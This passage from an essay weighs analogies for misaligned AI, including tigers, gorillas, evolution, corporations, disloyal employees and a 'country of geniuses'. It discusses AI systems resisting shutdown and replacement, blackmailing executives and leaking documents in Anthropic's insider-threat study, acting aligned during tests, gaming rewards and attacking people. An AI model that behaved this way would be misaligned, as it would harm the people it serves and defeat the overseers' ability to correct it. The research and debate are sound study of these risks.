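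The study gives some support to Freire and colleagues' fear that blaming the machine protects its makers. But participants who saw more planning, self-control or feeling in the AI systems they used were hardly more inclined to blame the AI in the cases. The correlations were 0.12 and 0.11, neither clearly different from zero. Telling people to stop thinking of AI as an agent might therefore change little. A rule about who is accountable for the AI would do more, and one participant proposed one unprompted: "If a machine cannot be held accountable, then its creator should bear the burden."

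None of the four cases involved an AI with a goal of its own. Carro and Lagnado's results suggest that jurors might give such an AI a larger share of the fault, and victims would then lose more when the court removed that share.

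## Comparing AI to animals, species and other minds

American courts treat someone who keeps a tiger much like a company that stores explosives, even though a tiger has goals and explosives don't. The philosopher Joseph Carlsmith makes the same distinction in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2021). He observes that radioactive contamination can spread and is difficult to remove, but it has no aim of spreading. A capable AI system that sought power would be trying to defeat the people who wanted to contain it.

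Speakers who want an audience to picture a misaligned AI can compare it to something that has goals. The table lists what five of these comparisons imply.

| Comparison | Where the goals come from | Who is stronger | Remedy it suggests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Enchanted broom | An order, carried out literally | The broom, which works faster than its master can react | Word the order well and keep a way to stop in time |
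| Humans and gorillas | Humans' own wants | Humans | Don't create a more intelligent species |
| Tiger or lion cub | An inborn nature | The owner at first, the animal later | Don't raise one unless its nature is known |
| Evolution and contraception | Drives that used to lead to children | Humans, who can separate sex from reproduction | Don't trust good behaviour in training alone |
| Mother and infant | Maternal instinct | The mother | Make the stronger party care about the weaker |

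### The sorcerer's apprentice

Norbert Wiener founded cybernetics, the study of control and communication in animals and machines. In *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation* (1960), he attacked the popular belief that machines must stay under control because nothing can come out of them that people haven't put in. He pointed to checkers programs that learned to beat their own programmer after 10 to 20 hours of practice.

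Wiener illustrated the danger with the fable of the sorcerer's apprentice, which Boudry later used for AI programs that multiply. A boy enchants a broom to carry water and almost drowns before his master returns. Wiener remarked that if the boy had needed to search his master's library for the charm to stop the broom, he might have drowned before finding it. Wiener gave a similar example of a bottle factory programmed for maximum output, whose owner goes bankrupt because he learns six months too late that he should have stopped production.

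Being able to stop a machine eventually is less useful the faster it runs. A factory that makes 100,000 bottles a day and sells 60,000 accumulates about 7.3 million unsold bottles in six months. One that worked ten times as fast and sold no more would accumulate as many in about eight days.

Wiener also thought that people were likely to give the wrong order. In W. W. Jacobs's story "The Monkey's Paw", a man wishes for £200 and receives it as compensation after factory machinery kills his son. Wiener feared that a machine that learned strategy from war games could similarly win on points even if the nation did not survive. He therefore argued that people had to be sure that the purpose they put into a machine was the one they really desired.

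The broom story still fits a trading program that follows a badly chosen rule. It fits current language models less well, because they usually understand what people mean. Mythos 5, for example, probably didn't attack out of ignorance of what people wanted. The broom also doesn't try to keep the boy out of the library.

Wiener's article also compares machines to slaves, which comes closer to misalignment. People want a slave to be both intelligent and subservient, he wrote, but complete intelligence and complete subservience don't go together. He thought a clever Greek slave in ancient Rome must often have dominated a less intelligent master. Such a slave understood his orders and had aims of his own. But he already had aims before anyone enslaved him, so the comparison doesn't explain how a machine would acquire any.

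### Gorillas and new species

In *Human Compatible*, the Berkeley computer scientist Stuart Russell calls the prospect of machines more intelligent than people "the gorilla problem". The ancestors of today's gorillas also gave rise to humans, and the gorillas' future now depends on what humans do.

The gorilla comparison helps correct the common misunderstanding that a dangerous AI must be malicious. People don't hate gorillas, but they endanger them by clearing their habitat for timber and farmland. An AI could likewise endanger people through indifference.

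The technology writer Kevin Kelly argued that "smarter than humans" is meaningless because intelligence has many dimensions. In *Many Experts Say We Shouldn't Worry About Superintelligent AI. They're Wrong* (2019), Russell replies that chimpanzees probably have better short-term memory than people, for example when recalling strings of digits, yet they survive only because humans allow it.

Carlsmith finds the argument suggestive but far from conclusive. Chimpanzees are much more intelligent than mice, yet they never controlled the fate of mice. Humans may also owe their position to accumulated culture and technology as much as to intelligence, since a single uneducated person without tools would do worse than a chimpanzee in many places. Most importantly, chimpanzees did nothing to steer human evolution, whereas people control much of the process that produces AI, though Carlsmith adds that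 this control may not be adequate.

Because the gorillas had no say, their case also suggests few remedies beyond preventing humans from evolving. Russell bases his own remedy on his account of how machines work. In what he calls the standard model, a machine pursues a fixed objective that people specify, but people can't specify everything they care about. A sufficiently intelligent machine would also prevent anyone from switching it off, because it could not reach its objective if it were off. Russell therefore wants engineers to replace the standard model.

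Russell's account doesn't depend on AI having animal instincts, so it avoids a frequent rebuttal. *AI Risk Skepticism, A Comprehensive Survey* (2023) quotes the sceptic Michael Shermer, who thinks most prophecies of AI doom rest on a false analogy between human nature and computer nature, because computers lack emotions. The survey replies that a machine built to make paperclips could wipe out humanity simply because it had calculated that this would help. People who have heard only about gorillas or tigers may not know this reply, and may think that by refuting the comparison Shermer has also refuted the risk.

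Comparing AI to aliens, as Harari does, also presents it as stronger than us. But aliens would arrive with their goals already formed, whereas people train AI, mostly on human writing.

Steven Byrnes argued in 2025 that economists mislead themselves when they treat advanced AI as another technology rather than a new intelligent species. Earlier machines took over some tasks and left others to people, so displaced workers could usually find new jobs. A species that could do everything people do would leave no tasks for those workers to move to.

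Russell has made a similar point with an imaginary technology that produces a twin of every person on Earth. The twin is more cheerful, less hungover and willing to work for nothing. He says no one would still have a job, according to a transcript from the World Economic Forum (2022). He also recalls a dinner at Davos in 2015 where several Nobel laureates in economics, invited to discuss the digital economy, wanted to talk about unemployment caused by AI.

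The twins put everyone out of work, but they are perfectly obedient and want nothing their owners don't want. So describing AI as a new kind of worker, or even a new species, can convey how much it could do without conveying that it might be misaligned.

### Cubs

In Geoffrey Hinton's comparison of AI to a tiger cub, the danger comes from the animal's nature. He said in CBS News' *"Godfather of AI" Geoffrey Hinton warns AI could take control from humans* that the "best way to understand it emotionally" is to think of someone who has a really cute tiger cub. Unless the owner can be very sure that it won't want to kill them when it's grown up, they should worry. Ajeya Cotra, who studies risks from advanced AI, has made a similar comparison to people raising lion cubs or baby chimpanzees. The AI researcher Matthew Barnett (2024) quotes her in *Against most, but not all, AI risk analogies* as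 saying that it may not matter how well they have raised the animal, because "it could just tear off your face when it's an adult".

The cub and aircraft comparisons both show danger appearing after a period that seems safe, which the gorilla and bomb comparisons leave out. The cub's owner is in control for the first months and can take false comfort from them, as an engineer could from the first 300 flights of aircraft that would later crash. The cub is the better illustration because people know that cubs grow up.

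However, a tiger's nature is settled before its owner meets it. Developers choose the data and rewards that shape an AI system, so they have far more influence over what it becomes than an owner has over a tiger. The cub behaves gently because it is small and playful, not because it has worked out that gentleness will keep it alive until it is strong. People also know from experience what adult tigers do, but nobody has seen the more powerful AI that the adult tiger stands for.

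### A mother and her infant

At a conference in Las Vegas in August 2025, Hinton compared AI and humans to a mother and her baby. He expects AI agents to seek survival and control, so he thinks that trying to dominate them will fail and that companies should give them "maternal instincts" instead. Rogelberg (2025) reports in *'Godfather of AI' says tech companies should imbue AI models* that a baby and its mother were the only existing case Hinton could point to in which the less intelligent party controls the more intelligent one.

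A baby controls its mother by crying, and this works only because she already cares about it. Hinton therefore proposes giving up the subservience that Wiener thought incompatible with intelligence and relying on the AI's own goals. The comparison doesn't show how to give an AI those goals. Maternal care in mammals took many millions of years to evolve, and some mothers still neglect or harm their children.

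Hinton argues that the instinct would last because most of the caring AI mothers wouldn't want us to die, and so wouldn't want to get rid of it. Russell uses the same logic about the off switch. An agent protects whatever goal it has, since losing the goal would mean failing at it. The tendency that makes a bad goal hard to correct would also make a good one stable. But Hinton claims this only of most such systems, and one powerful system that lost the instinct might be enough to cause a disaster.

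Some people would object to the remedy even if it worked. A mother decides what her baby eats and where it sleeps, but normally only until it grows up. In Hinton's version humanity would stay an infant, so people would survive but lose control.

### Evolution and contraception

The comparison with evolution differs from the others because it is meant to explain, in four steps, how a system could end up with goals nobody gave it. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares have both used it for years.

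The comparison starts with natural selection, in which genes that lead to more surviving copies of themselves become more common. Biologists call this success inclusive genetic fitness, where "inclusive" means it counts copies passed on through relatives as well as through a person's own children.

Our ancestors didn't know what genes were and could not have tried to spread them. Natural selection instead favored hunger, sexual desire and affection for children, because people who had these tended to leave more descendants. In an essay on the site Read the Sequences, Yudkowsky observes that our brains "don't perform a check for reproductive efficacy before granting us sexual pleasure".

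Then contraception changed the environment. Suppose sexual desire leads a couple to have sex 1,500 times over the years, and one occasion in 250 results in a birth. They will have six children on average. With contraception that prevents 99 in 100 of those births, they will have 0.06. Their desire is just as strong, but it no longer leads to many births, which is the effect that made it common.

Before contraception, a couple who wanted only children and a couple who wanted only sex would both have had large families. Selection would have favoured them equally, and nobody could have told them apart by counting their children. With contraception, their family sizes would differ, because the second couple could have sex without having children.

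The last step applies this to AI training, which adjusts a system toward whatever behaviour scores well, just as selection favoured whatever behaviour left descendants. As long as programmers check every change, a system that wants to write good code may score the same as one that wants its changes to go live. Soares expects the difference to appear suddenly. In a passage that Barnett quotes, he predicts that an AI will at some point become able to master fields such as physics and bioengineering, and that "in the same stroke" its alignment will turn out to be shallow.

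In *Humans aren't fitness maximizers*, Soares argues that people don't literally optimise for genetic fitness and regularly give some of it up for other things. He hopes this is uncontroversial. He also makes a more ambitious claim, that if an AI valued goodness only in the way that people value fitness, the future would not be particularly good. He accepts that this is more open to argument.

### Pope's objection

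Quintin Pope, an AI researcher, thinks the step about the changed environment is wrong. In the text Barnett quotes, Pope points out that people learn throughout their lives from rewards and from their own mistaken predictions. Nobody finished training in the ancestral environment and then entered the modern one, so he regards ancestral and modern humans as two separate training runs.

If one identical twin grows up among hunter-gatherers and has many children, while the other grows up in a modern city and has few, then different experience has produced different adults from the same starting point. The worry about AI is instead that a single trained system will behave well in testing and badly after release. The human counterpart would be to move the adult hunter-gatherer to the city and see whether he stopped caring about what he used to care about. He might well use contraception there,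 but he would probably still love his children.

Pope (2023), in *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn*, also disputes the sudden leap in abilities that Soares calls the "sharp left turn". An animal learns a great deal in its lifetime, but almost all of that learning is lost when its generation dies, and selection only slightly changes the balance of traits in the next. Pope argues that human abilities took off once culture let people keep what earlier generations had learned. Developers can't expect a similar jump from ending this loss, because a neural network already keeps what it has learned from one training step to the next.

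Pope's objection weakens the ambitious claim much more than the modest one. Without using contraception as an example, a defender can still point out that selection for leaving descendants produced creatures who want other things, even in the environment where the selection took place. *Genetic fitness is a measure of selection strength*, a post that criticises the standard argument from evolution, also led to a distinction between a weaker and a stronger form of that argument, and its author does not object to the weaker one. One argument in the same exchange is that reinforcement learning will produce the simplest way to match human values on the training data, which need not involve holding those values.

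Barnett asks why people don't compare AI training to learning within a single lifetime instead. That comparison is more reassuring, since most children who grow up with kind parents become reasonably kind. It doesn't remove the problem, though, because a child whose parents reward good marks may come to love learning, come to love praise, or learn to cheat, and the parents can't tell which from the school report.

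There is now also evidence that doesn't depend on either comparison. One trained system, Mythos 5, treated real people as if they were part of a simulation. This fits Pope's own description of a relevant example, a system that has finished training and then meets a different environment. But it is only one kind of failure in a few models, and it doesn't show that more capable systems will have goals as remote from their training as Soares expects.

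### Barnett's case against most analogies

Barnett objects to nearly all of these comparisons. His argument runs roughly as follows.

1. People often present analogies as arguments about what AI will do, or audiences take them that way.
2. For almost any analogy that makes AI look dangerous, another fits about as well and makes it look safe.
3. Speakers choose between them for the image they evoke, without showing that their choice is the more natural one.
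4. An analogy chosen in this way can show that misalignment is possible, but not that it is likely.
5. Audiences nevertheless come away with a detailed and false picture, which they mistake for a model of how AI works.

He concludes that people should rely on analogies much less and make detailed arguments about AI itself.

Barnett's main example is Cotra's chimpanzee. He asks why she didn't choose a golden retriever, and suspects that a friendly dog would have undermined her thesis. Edward Clint, an earlier sceptic, made a similar comparison in a 2017 article discussed in *AI Risk Skepticism, A Comprehensive Survey*. He argued that people bred animals to serve them and will make AI to serve them too. The survey replies sarcastically, implying that dogs raised in homes have been dangerous.

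Cotra rejected one friendly comparison, with Google Maps, because engineers decided what Google Maps should do and wrote the code for it, whereas nobody writes an AI model's behaviour in that way. This is a good reason to compare AI to an animal instead of a program, but it is no reason to choose a chimpanzee over a golden retriever, since nobody wrote either animal's behaviour.

Barnett accepts analogies as evidence only when a speaker collects all the relevant cases, not just the vivid ones, to establish how often something happens. Even then, the answer depends on which cases count as relevant. Dogs rarely kill their owners, so someone who counts the animals that people have bred as companions will be optimistic. The geographer Jared Diamond counted 148 species of large wild mammals that people might have domesticated, and found that they had succeeded with only 14. Someone who starts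 from his count will put the chance of success at about one in ten, but neither count is an estimate for AI.

Carlsmith estimates the likelihood of an AI catastrophe by 2070 without relying on an analogy. He divides the argument into six premises, including that there will be strong incentives to build systems that can plan and understand power, and that aligned systems will be much harder to build than misaligned ones that look attractive to deploy. In 2021 he put the overall probability at about 5 per cent, and by May 2022 at more than 10. Small changes in the steps can produce a revision of that size, since six steps at 60 per cent each multiply to about 5 per cent, and at 70 per cent each to about 12. The estimates are subjective, as he says, but a critic can dispute a particular step, which is much harder to do with a comparison to chimpanzees.

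### Chimpanzee or golden retriever

Which of the two animals is the better comparison depends on whether training gives an AI system the goals its developers want or only the behaviour they look for. Dog breeders got both the goals and the behaviour they wanted. In 1959 the Soviet geneticist Dmitry Belyaev began breeding silver foxes, selecting the calmest around people, and within a few generations some cubs were wagging their tails at their keepers. Foxes don't know what the breeder is looking for, so a calm fox is almost always tame. But an AI system that recognises a test can act tame during it without having the goals its developers want.

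*A mathematical theory of evolution for self-designing AIs* (2026) models AI systems that design their descendants while people decide which systems get resources. Unlike biological mutations, which are random, the design changes are strongly directed. If deceiving human evaluators brings a system more success than its real ability would, selection favours both ability and deception.

*The Coevolution and Coexistence of Humans and AI* (2026) finds that alignment that puts an AI at a disadvantage can survive selection if people reward aligned systems in particular. If people help every system equally, misaligned systems get the same benefits without the disadvantage, even when aligned systems have made humanity richer and more capable.

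A small example shows why people need to judge alignment accurately. Suppose a self-directed AI system, one that pursues its own ends, makes 100 copies of itself, while an aligned one makes 90 because helping people uses up resources. People then add 20 copies of each system they judge to be aligned. If they always judge correctly, the aligned systems reach 110 copies against 100 for the self-directed ones, and they spread. If half of the self-directed systems pass as aligned, they also average 110 and the aligned systems lose their advantage. If more than half pass, the aligned systems die out.

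Whether a developer is in the dog breeder's position depends on whether they can tell an aligned system from a good imitation. This doesn't settle which animal is the better comparison, but researchers can investigate whether developers have that ability, so the choice need not be a matter of taste.

### Whether extrapolation is any better

Barnett also described the future he expected, while stressing that this was not an argument. He expected AI systems to be created within human society, to fill jobs shaped for humans, and to share many of our concepts because they learn from our data. People would inspect and select them, progress would be incremental, and regulation would increase. He called this a straightforward extrapolation of 2024 trends and said that much could still go wrong.

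David Manheim, who criticised the comparison between AI and pathogens, replied that this was "analogy with extra steps". Barnett offered no detailed mechanism or concrete predictions, so he was relying on informal judgement, which is itself full of metaphor. Even the word "straightforward" suggests that a straight line is the simplest way to continue a trend. Suppose an AI system can handle one-hour tasks one year and two-hour tasks the next. Five years after the first measurement, a straight line reaches six hours and yearly doubling reaches 32. Both fit the two measurements, so choosing one means deciding what kind of growth this resembles.

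Manheim's reply counts against the claim that extrapolation doesn't rely on comparison, but showing that extrapolation is also weak doesn't make the chimpanzee comparison stronger. Extrapolation also has the advantage, which Manheim doesn't mention, that people can see when its predictions are wrong. Events since 2024 have supported Barnett on how widely people would use AI. But AI agents have also attacked outside companies, which fits poorly with his claim that the behaviour of AI systems "will be determined directly by our engineering".

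Another commenter, Chris Leong, argued that most people need something concrete, so giving up analogies would mean giving up persuasion. He recommended offering two plausible comparisons and explaining which is closer and why. He defended the chimpanzee comparison as a warning that appearances can deceive, for people who assume that treating an AI kindly will make it moral. Barnett answered that he saw no strong reason to think appearances were deceiving in this case. That was a fair answer in January 2024, but it is harder to defend now that models behave differently when they detect a test. Such behaviour still falls well short of a plan to seize power.

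### Does the objection apply to hazards too?

Most of the ten analogies on Barnett's list are about minds, but two are about hazards. Hinton remarks that everyone loses a nuclear war, and Carlsmith compares AI to an engineered virus. Barnett's complaint that analogies are chosen selectively certainly applies to both. Nuclear physics also gave us radiotherapy, but a speaker who wants to alarm people will mention the bomb.

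Comparing AI to a bomb is less useful than comparing it to a chimpanzee for judging whether misalignment is possible or likely. The chimpanzee is at least an example of a creature that can grow up with aims its keeper didn't choose. The bomb comparison shows only that a technology can kill a great many people, and gives no reason to think AI could do so against its owner's wishes.

Barnett thinks that analogies frequently plant a detailed false picture in the audience's mind, whatever the speaker intends. This is a more general form of the critics' third premise, and it has the same weakness, because he didn't measure the effect. If he is right, comparing AI to a tiger instead of a bomb wouldn't solve the critics' problem, because the tiger would also give listeners a false picture.

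His objection is weakest where a speaker names the shared feature and the conclusion depends on nothing else. *Analogy bank for AI safety*, a collection of comparisons for advocates, gives an example argument. Cigarettes might do more harm than good, and governments regulate them. AI might also do more harm than good, so governments should regulate it too. The author adds that the two must be sufficiently similar in the relevant ways. Here the only relevant similarity is the chance of doing more harm than good, so it doesn't matter that cigarettes lack goals.

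Arguments from the chimpanzee to the behaviour of AI, by contrast, depend on AI having a nature that a good upbringing can't change, which is exactly what the two sides disagree about. Barnett's objection is therefore more serious for agent comparisons, which people use to predict what AI will do, than for a hazard comparison that supports only a claim about regulation. It applies fully to a hazard comparison used to predict behaviour, for example to argue that AI will stay under its owner's control because bombs do.

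## Comparing AI to companies, employees and states

Comparing AI to companies, employees or foreign states suggests more ways to control it than comparing it to a chimpanzee, which a keeper can only train or lock up. People control companies, employees and states with laws, contracts, audits and treaties. These work partly because those bound by them have something to lose, which may not be true of AI systems.

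### Companies as slow AI

In 2023 Rob Wiblin, host of the podcast 80,000 Hours, asked Ajeya Cotra, on a sceptic's behalf, why people should fear a machine-learning system when they don't fear that the economy, which nobody fully understands, will suddenly wreck them. Cotra answered that plenty of people think the economy is already rebelling, and that corporations might be a closer comparison. A corporation consists of people, but it often pursues things that are not a simple average of what they want.

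A company can even do something that nobody in charge of it wants. Suppose its three directors vote separately on whether a product is legal, safe and profitable, and the company launches the product only if all three votes pass. One director doubts that it is legal, another that it is safe, and the third that it is profitable, so each would reject it. But each vote passes two to one, and the company launches the product.

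The science-fiction writer Charles Stross had gone further in *Dude, you broke the Future!*, a talk at a hackers' congress in Leipzig in 2017, where he called corporations "very old, very slow" AIs. They have goals and legal personhood, and they can replace any of their staff, including a chief executive who damages the business. A company's stated goal may be to make cars or beer, but it also has to bring in revenue or it will go bust or get bought. Stross compared this to the paperclip maximiser, an imaginary AI whose only goal is to turn all the metal in the solar system into paperclips.

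A company usually earns its revenue by pursuing its stated goal, but it may also change its surroundings so that it earns revenue whether or not it pursues that goal. Stross's example was the car industry, which pays lobbyists to win laws that favour cars over buses and trams. He described the 1.25 million people who die on the roads each year as a side effect of the push to sell cars. Comparing AI to the car industry comes much closer to describing misalignment than comparing it to a car, because a car has no goals.

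Governments use regulators to restrain companies, and Stross described two ways this fails. Few people outside an industry understand it, so regulators often hire insiders, who may keep helping their former colleagues. Regulators are also slow. Stross thought the European rule requiring websites to warn visitors about cookies, the small files that track them, would have been a good idea in 1993, but it arrived in 2011. Tim Berners-Lee, who invented the web, had observed that it went through five years of change every calendar year, which made the rule 90 years late. Stross expected regulators to do even worse with real AI, which would change faster still. Cotra likewise found the economy much less frightening than AI because people understand it better and it moves at a human pace.

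Companies also have a safeguard that AI systems lack. A company needs employees to carry out its plans, and any of them may refuse, resign or take documents to a newspaper. That safeguard weakens as companies automate, which Stross said they were doing very rapidly.

Stross did not intend his comparison as a warning about misaligned AI. He saw little evidence that human-like, self-directed AI was coming soon, and he thought Elon Musk feared in software what he failed to notice in his own companies. Boing Boing (2017) summarised the point as billionaires projecting their fears of their own businesses onto computers. O'Reilly's *Four short links* (2018) reduced the talk to "don't worry about AI", since corporations were already the runaway artificial entity. So comparing AI to an agent can also draw attention away from misalignment, if the audience decides that the familiar agent is the real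 danger.

The writer Ted Chiang had similarly argued that the danger to civilisation was runaway capitalism, not AI. A reply on the blog Slate Star Codex, *Maybe The Real Superintelligent AI Is Extremely Smart Computers* (2018), accepted that corporations resemble superintelligent AI but rejected his conclusion. It placed both in a wider class of non-human optimisers, along with evolution, capitalism and politics, which optimise relentlessly for reproduction, money and votes respectively. If so, the trouble people have controlling companies is a reason to worry about AI as well.

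In a newspaper interview that the NZ Herald carried, Stuart Russell suggested thinking of the fossil-fuel industry as an AI system with human components. In his account, people gave it the fixed objective of maximising profit and "it has won", outwitting the rest of the human race. This applies his criticism of the standard model of AI to shareholder capitalism.

A comparison with oil or tobacco becomes a comparison with an agent when the focus moves from the product to the company that sells it. However, a speaker who mentions Big Tobacco is usually comparing the AI company to the tobacco company and the chatbot to the cigarette. The audience then hears that people at the AI company may deceive them for money, which is a claim about human motives. To describe misalignment, the speaker would have to compare the AI system itself to the tobacco company, and its developer to the government whose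 tar test the companies learned to pass.

### Hiring someone you cannot watch

An employer cannot see everything an employee does. Economists call the resulting difficulty the principal-agent problem. One party, the principal, relies on another, the agent, who knows things the principal does not and may want different things. ("Agent" here means someone who acts for somebody else.)

*Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield, 2018) applies this problem to AI. A complete employment contract would fix the employee's reward for every action in every circumstance, but real contracts have gaps because nobody can foresee every circumstance, drafting takes time, and courts cannot verify everything that happened. A developer who trains an AI system with rewards leaves similar gaps when specifying what counts as success. For example, OpenAI rewarded a system for scoring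 points in a boat-racing game, and it learned to circle and hit the same targets repeatedly without finishing the race.

Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield call such errors "routine, predictable, and largely unavoidable", not accidents. Two years earlier, *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* had classed the same kind of error as accidents. The problem remains for language models. *Societal Alignment Frameworks Can Improve LLM Alignment* (2025) explains that a complete contract would have to assign the right reward to every possible answer to every possible prompt.

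Rewarding what is easy to measure can also worsen work that is hard to measure. Paying a garage's mechanics for each repair gives them a reason to invent faults, because the garage can count repairs but cannot easily check whether a diagnosis is honest. Economists therefore sometimes recommend a weaker reward for the measurable task. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield suggest the same for a self-driving car, where a strong reward for speed might make the car less considerate of other drivers.

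Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield also ask why people manage with incomplete contracts. Suppose a contract pays a worker for each box she carries across a room and doesn't mention vases. If a vase appears in her path, she walks around it. A robot that learned the job in an empty room, rewarded only for moving boxes, will knock the vase over. The worker knows that law and custom add unwritten terms to her contract, and that she will be penalized for breaking them. They conclude that AI systems also need a way to consult such outside norms.

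Language models have since learned a lot about unwritten terms from human writing. But the robot lacks both the worker's knowledge of the norm and the worker's reason to follow it. Mythos 5 often attacked even though it knew the norm.

Human agents also have their own aims before anyone hires them, whereas an AI system's goal comes from its designers. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield point out that this seems to make the relationship cooperative, but that a conflict arises as soon as the reward differs from what people value. A capable system might then withhold information to stop its designers from correcting the reward. So the employee comparison is right about the conflict, but an AI's conflicting aims come from its training rather than from a life outside work.

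### What an AI system has to lose

Employers rely on the threat of punishment when they cannot watch their employees. Suppose an employee would gain 10 by selling a secret and would lose 100 if the company found out. If the chance of discovery is *p*, the expected loss is 100 × *p*, which exceeds the gain when *p* is above 10 per cent. A company that discovers one leak in five therefore deters the employee, who would expect to lose 20. But if the employee would lose only 5 when caught, even certain discovery would not deter the sale.

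This assumes that the employee keeps the gain. If the company catches the leak in time to stop it, the attempt is worth 10 × (1 − *p*) − 5 × *p*, which falls below zero when *p* exceeds two thirds. If an employee who is caught loses only the gain, trying is worthwhile whenever there is any chance of success. A company has to block leaks by someone with little to lose, because the threat of punishment will not deter them.

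Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield list what the worker risks by breaking the vase. An AI system would risk much less.

| What the worker may lose | What an AI system may lose |
|---|---|
| Money to pay for the vase | Nothing, unless the law lets it own money |
| Her job and future earnings | Its chance to go on pursuing its goal, if the developer withdraws or retrains it |
| Her reputation with other employers | Little, since customers mostly blame the developer |
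| Her peace of mind, through guilt or shame | Possibly nothing, since it can write an apology without minding |

An AI system with a long-term goal may behave well to keep the chance to pursue it, but only if it expects good behaviour to preserve that chance. If a system values continued operation at 100 but believes there is a 95 per cent chance that its developer will soon replace it anyway, it expects to lose only 5 by being caught, so the threat of being withdrawn won't deter it from a breach worth 10. An employee who has been given notice of dismissal is in a similar position, and many companies cut off such an employee's computer access the same day.

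### Models as insider threats

Anthropic's June 2025 study *Agentic Misalignment* put AI models in a similar situation. It presented them as possible "insider threats", the security term for people who harm an organisation from a position of trust. Researchers placed models from several developers in invented companies, gave them harmless business goals, and let them read and send email. The models then learned that the company planned to replace them or that its plans conflicted with their assigned goals. Models from every developer sometimes harmed the company, for example by blackmailing an executive or leaking confidential documents. Direct instructions not to do such things reduced the behaviour but did not eliminate it.

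The researchers deliberately left the models few harmless ways to achieve their goals, so the study doesn't show how often this would happen in a real office. It does show that a model can behave like a disloyal employee without debts, grudges or instructions to do so. Barnett's complaint about the chimpanzee comparison, that speakers choose the frightening case, could apply here too, because most employees never betray their employers.

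*A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (2026) calls the comparison with human insiders "precise". According to the survey, the most dangerous insiders sincerely hold a slightly wrong version of the organisation's goals. They seem loyal, do valuable work and pass security audits, until something happens that the audits did not cover. Threats of punishment would not deter them, since they don't believe they are doing anything wrong.

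The survey adds that classifications of security threats usually start with the attacker, so they misclassify a threat that has no outside attacker. Critics of the bomb comparison make the same complaint. The survey also holds that no test before release can detect an insider of this kind, because it by definition behaves correctly under evaluation. That is true only if the system passes every test, and a system that recognises nine tests in ten may misbehave in the tenth and be detected.

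The employee comparison also treats an AI model as a single individual. Banks often require two employees to approve a large payment. If one employee in 1,000 is dishonest and the two are chosen independently, the chance that both are dishonest is one in a million. Suppose a bank replaces them with two copies of one AI model, and there is a one in 1,000 chance that the model has a hidden goal. The chance that both copies have it is still one in 1,000, so the second approval adds almost no protection.

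Being able to copy a model also helps the people who supervise it. Researchers can put a model through the same test repeatedly, as they did when they replayed Mythos 5's attack, whereas an employer can't repeat a job interview without the candidate remembering the earlier ones. A developer that finds a fault can correct every copy at once.

Freire and colleagues fear that agent language lets makers escape blame. This concern applies strongly to comparing AI to employees, since people do blame disloyal employees. Hou and colleagues gave participants warnings that included an account of the blackmail experiments. Before and after reading them, participants ranked how responsible the user, the developer or deployer, and the AI system were for harms such as a restaurant chatbot giving the wrong opening hours. The data favoured no change in the ranking of the user (a Bayes factor of 4.8) or of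 the developer or deployer (3.3). Reading about a disloyal AI apparently did not lead people to excuse its makers, at least for ordinary errors.

### Immigrants without passports

Harari compared AI to a population of immigrants in his January 2026 Davos talk. According to Digital Watch, he told leaders to expect millions of AI immigrants that would write better love poems than people, lie better, and travel at the speed of light. Like the immigrants some voters fear, he said, they would take jobs and change the culture, and their political loyalties might be doubtful. He asked every leader whether their country would recognise them as legal persons, who could own property, run companies and file lawsuits.

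The moderator, the neuroscientist Irene Tracey, replied that people still enjoy the Olympics even though many animals and machines outperform the athletes. She also thought human intelligence differs from AI because it develops over about 20 years of feeling and experience. Harari answered that people have never defined themselves by how fast they run, but do define themselves by their ability to think. The exchange was about what people would still value in themselves, not who would control the newcomers.

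An AI system of doubtful loyalty is not necessarily misaligned. If an AI system in Britain secretly serves the foreign company that built it, it is doing what its developer wants, and the threat to Britain comes from the company. The Anglo-Saxon mercenaries in the same talk illustrate misalignment better, because they stopped serving the king who hired them and began to act for themselves.

Comparing AI to immigrants also relies on a suspicion that most immigrants have done nothing to deserve, so a listener's opinion of AI may come to depend on their opinion of immigration. It suggests that officials could turn AI systems away at a border, but a country's own companies may build them at home. And immigrants have strong reasons to obey the law, such as homes, families and savings, that AI systems may lack.

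Legal personhood would give AI systems something to lose as well. A court can fine a company because the company owns money, and it could fine an AI system that owned money too. But an AI system with money could also hire people, buy computing power and pay lawyers, so the money that made it punishable would also make it more dangerous. Governments accept this trade-off with companies, and Stross's account of the car industry illustrates the harm that can result.

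### A country of geniuses

In *The Adolescence of Technology*, Dario Amodei (2026) compares advanced AI to a nation. He asks readers to imagine that they are the national security adviser of a major state, assessing the danger from 50 million people who appear somewhere in the world in about 2027, all more capable than any Nobel Prize winner. Gizmodo reported his supposition that this "country of geniuses" could take ten mental steps for every one that other countries take. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) reports his conclusion that this could be "the single most serious national security threat" in a century.

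Amodei wrote that the comparison was imperfect because the geniuses' motives could range from complete obedience to something "strange and alien". The danger from an obedient country would be misuse, since it would be like an enormous secret army belonging to whoever ran the datacentre. A misaligned country, with alien motives, would be a rival power even if it ran on its owner's computers. Amodei puts "autonomy risks" in one category and misuse for destruction and for seizing power in others.

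The phrase is often used without the caveat. In another piece on his website, Amodei uses "a country of geniuses in a datacenter" as a name for powerful AI, which may arrive if progress continues for another year or two, and there it describes only how capable the systems would be. The interviewer Dwarkesh Patel headed part of their conversation with the question of why China and America can't both "have" such a country. In that wording, the country is an asset that a government can hold, like a bomb, and Amodei's essay itself calls for strict export controls.

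Other objections concern how capable AI is. *The Country of Geniuses That Doesn't Exist*, written in early 2026, argued that the picture of a country of geniuses bore no resemblance to AI in ordinary workplaces, which lack perfect infrastructure and unlimited computing power. AI agents have become much more capable since then, which weakens this objection. In *On The Adolescence of Technology*, the blogger thezvi made the opposite criticism, that the essay treats genius as roughly the point where progress stops, when progress would continue. He also agreed with a critic who thought "autonomy risks" was too mild a name for the danger.

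The word "genius" is also a compliment. In *The Metaphor is the Message*, Brake criticises OpenAI's Sam Altman for comparing the energy needed to train a model with the energy needed to raise a child, because the comparison suggests that models deserve a similar investment. Amodei's phrase may have a similar effect. Most governments would welcome 50 million geniuses, so an audience can hear the phrase as an advertisement as well as a warning.

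The comparison to a country also misrepresents how the systems would relate to one another. Any human nation of 50 million people contains dissidents, defectors and spies, who give rival governments much of what they know about it. If the geniuses were copies of one model, they might all have the same hidden goal, in which case none would have a reason to defect. Rival states also deter each other by threatening cities and armies. The datacentre's owner could threaten to switch it off, but the threat would stop working once copies were running elsewhere.

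### Orders, bribes and private aims

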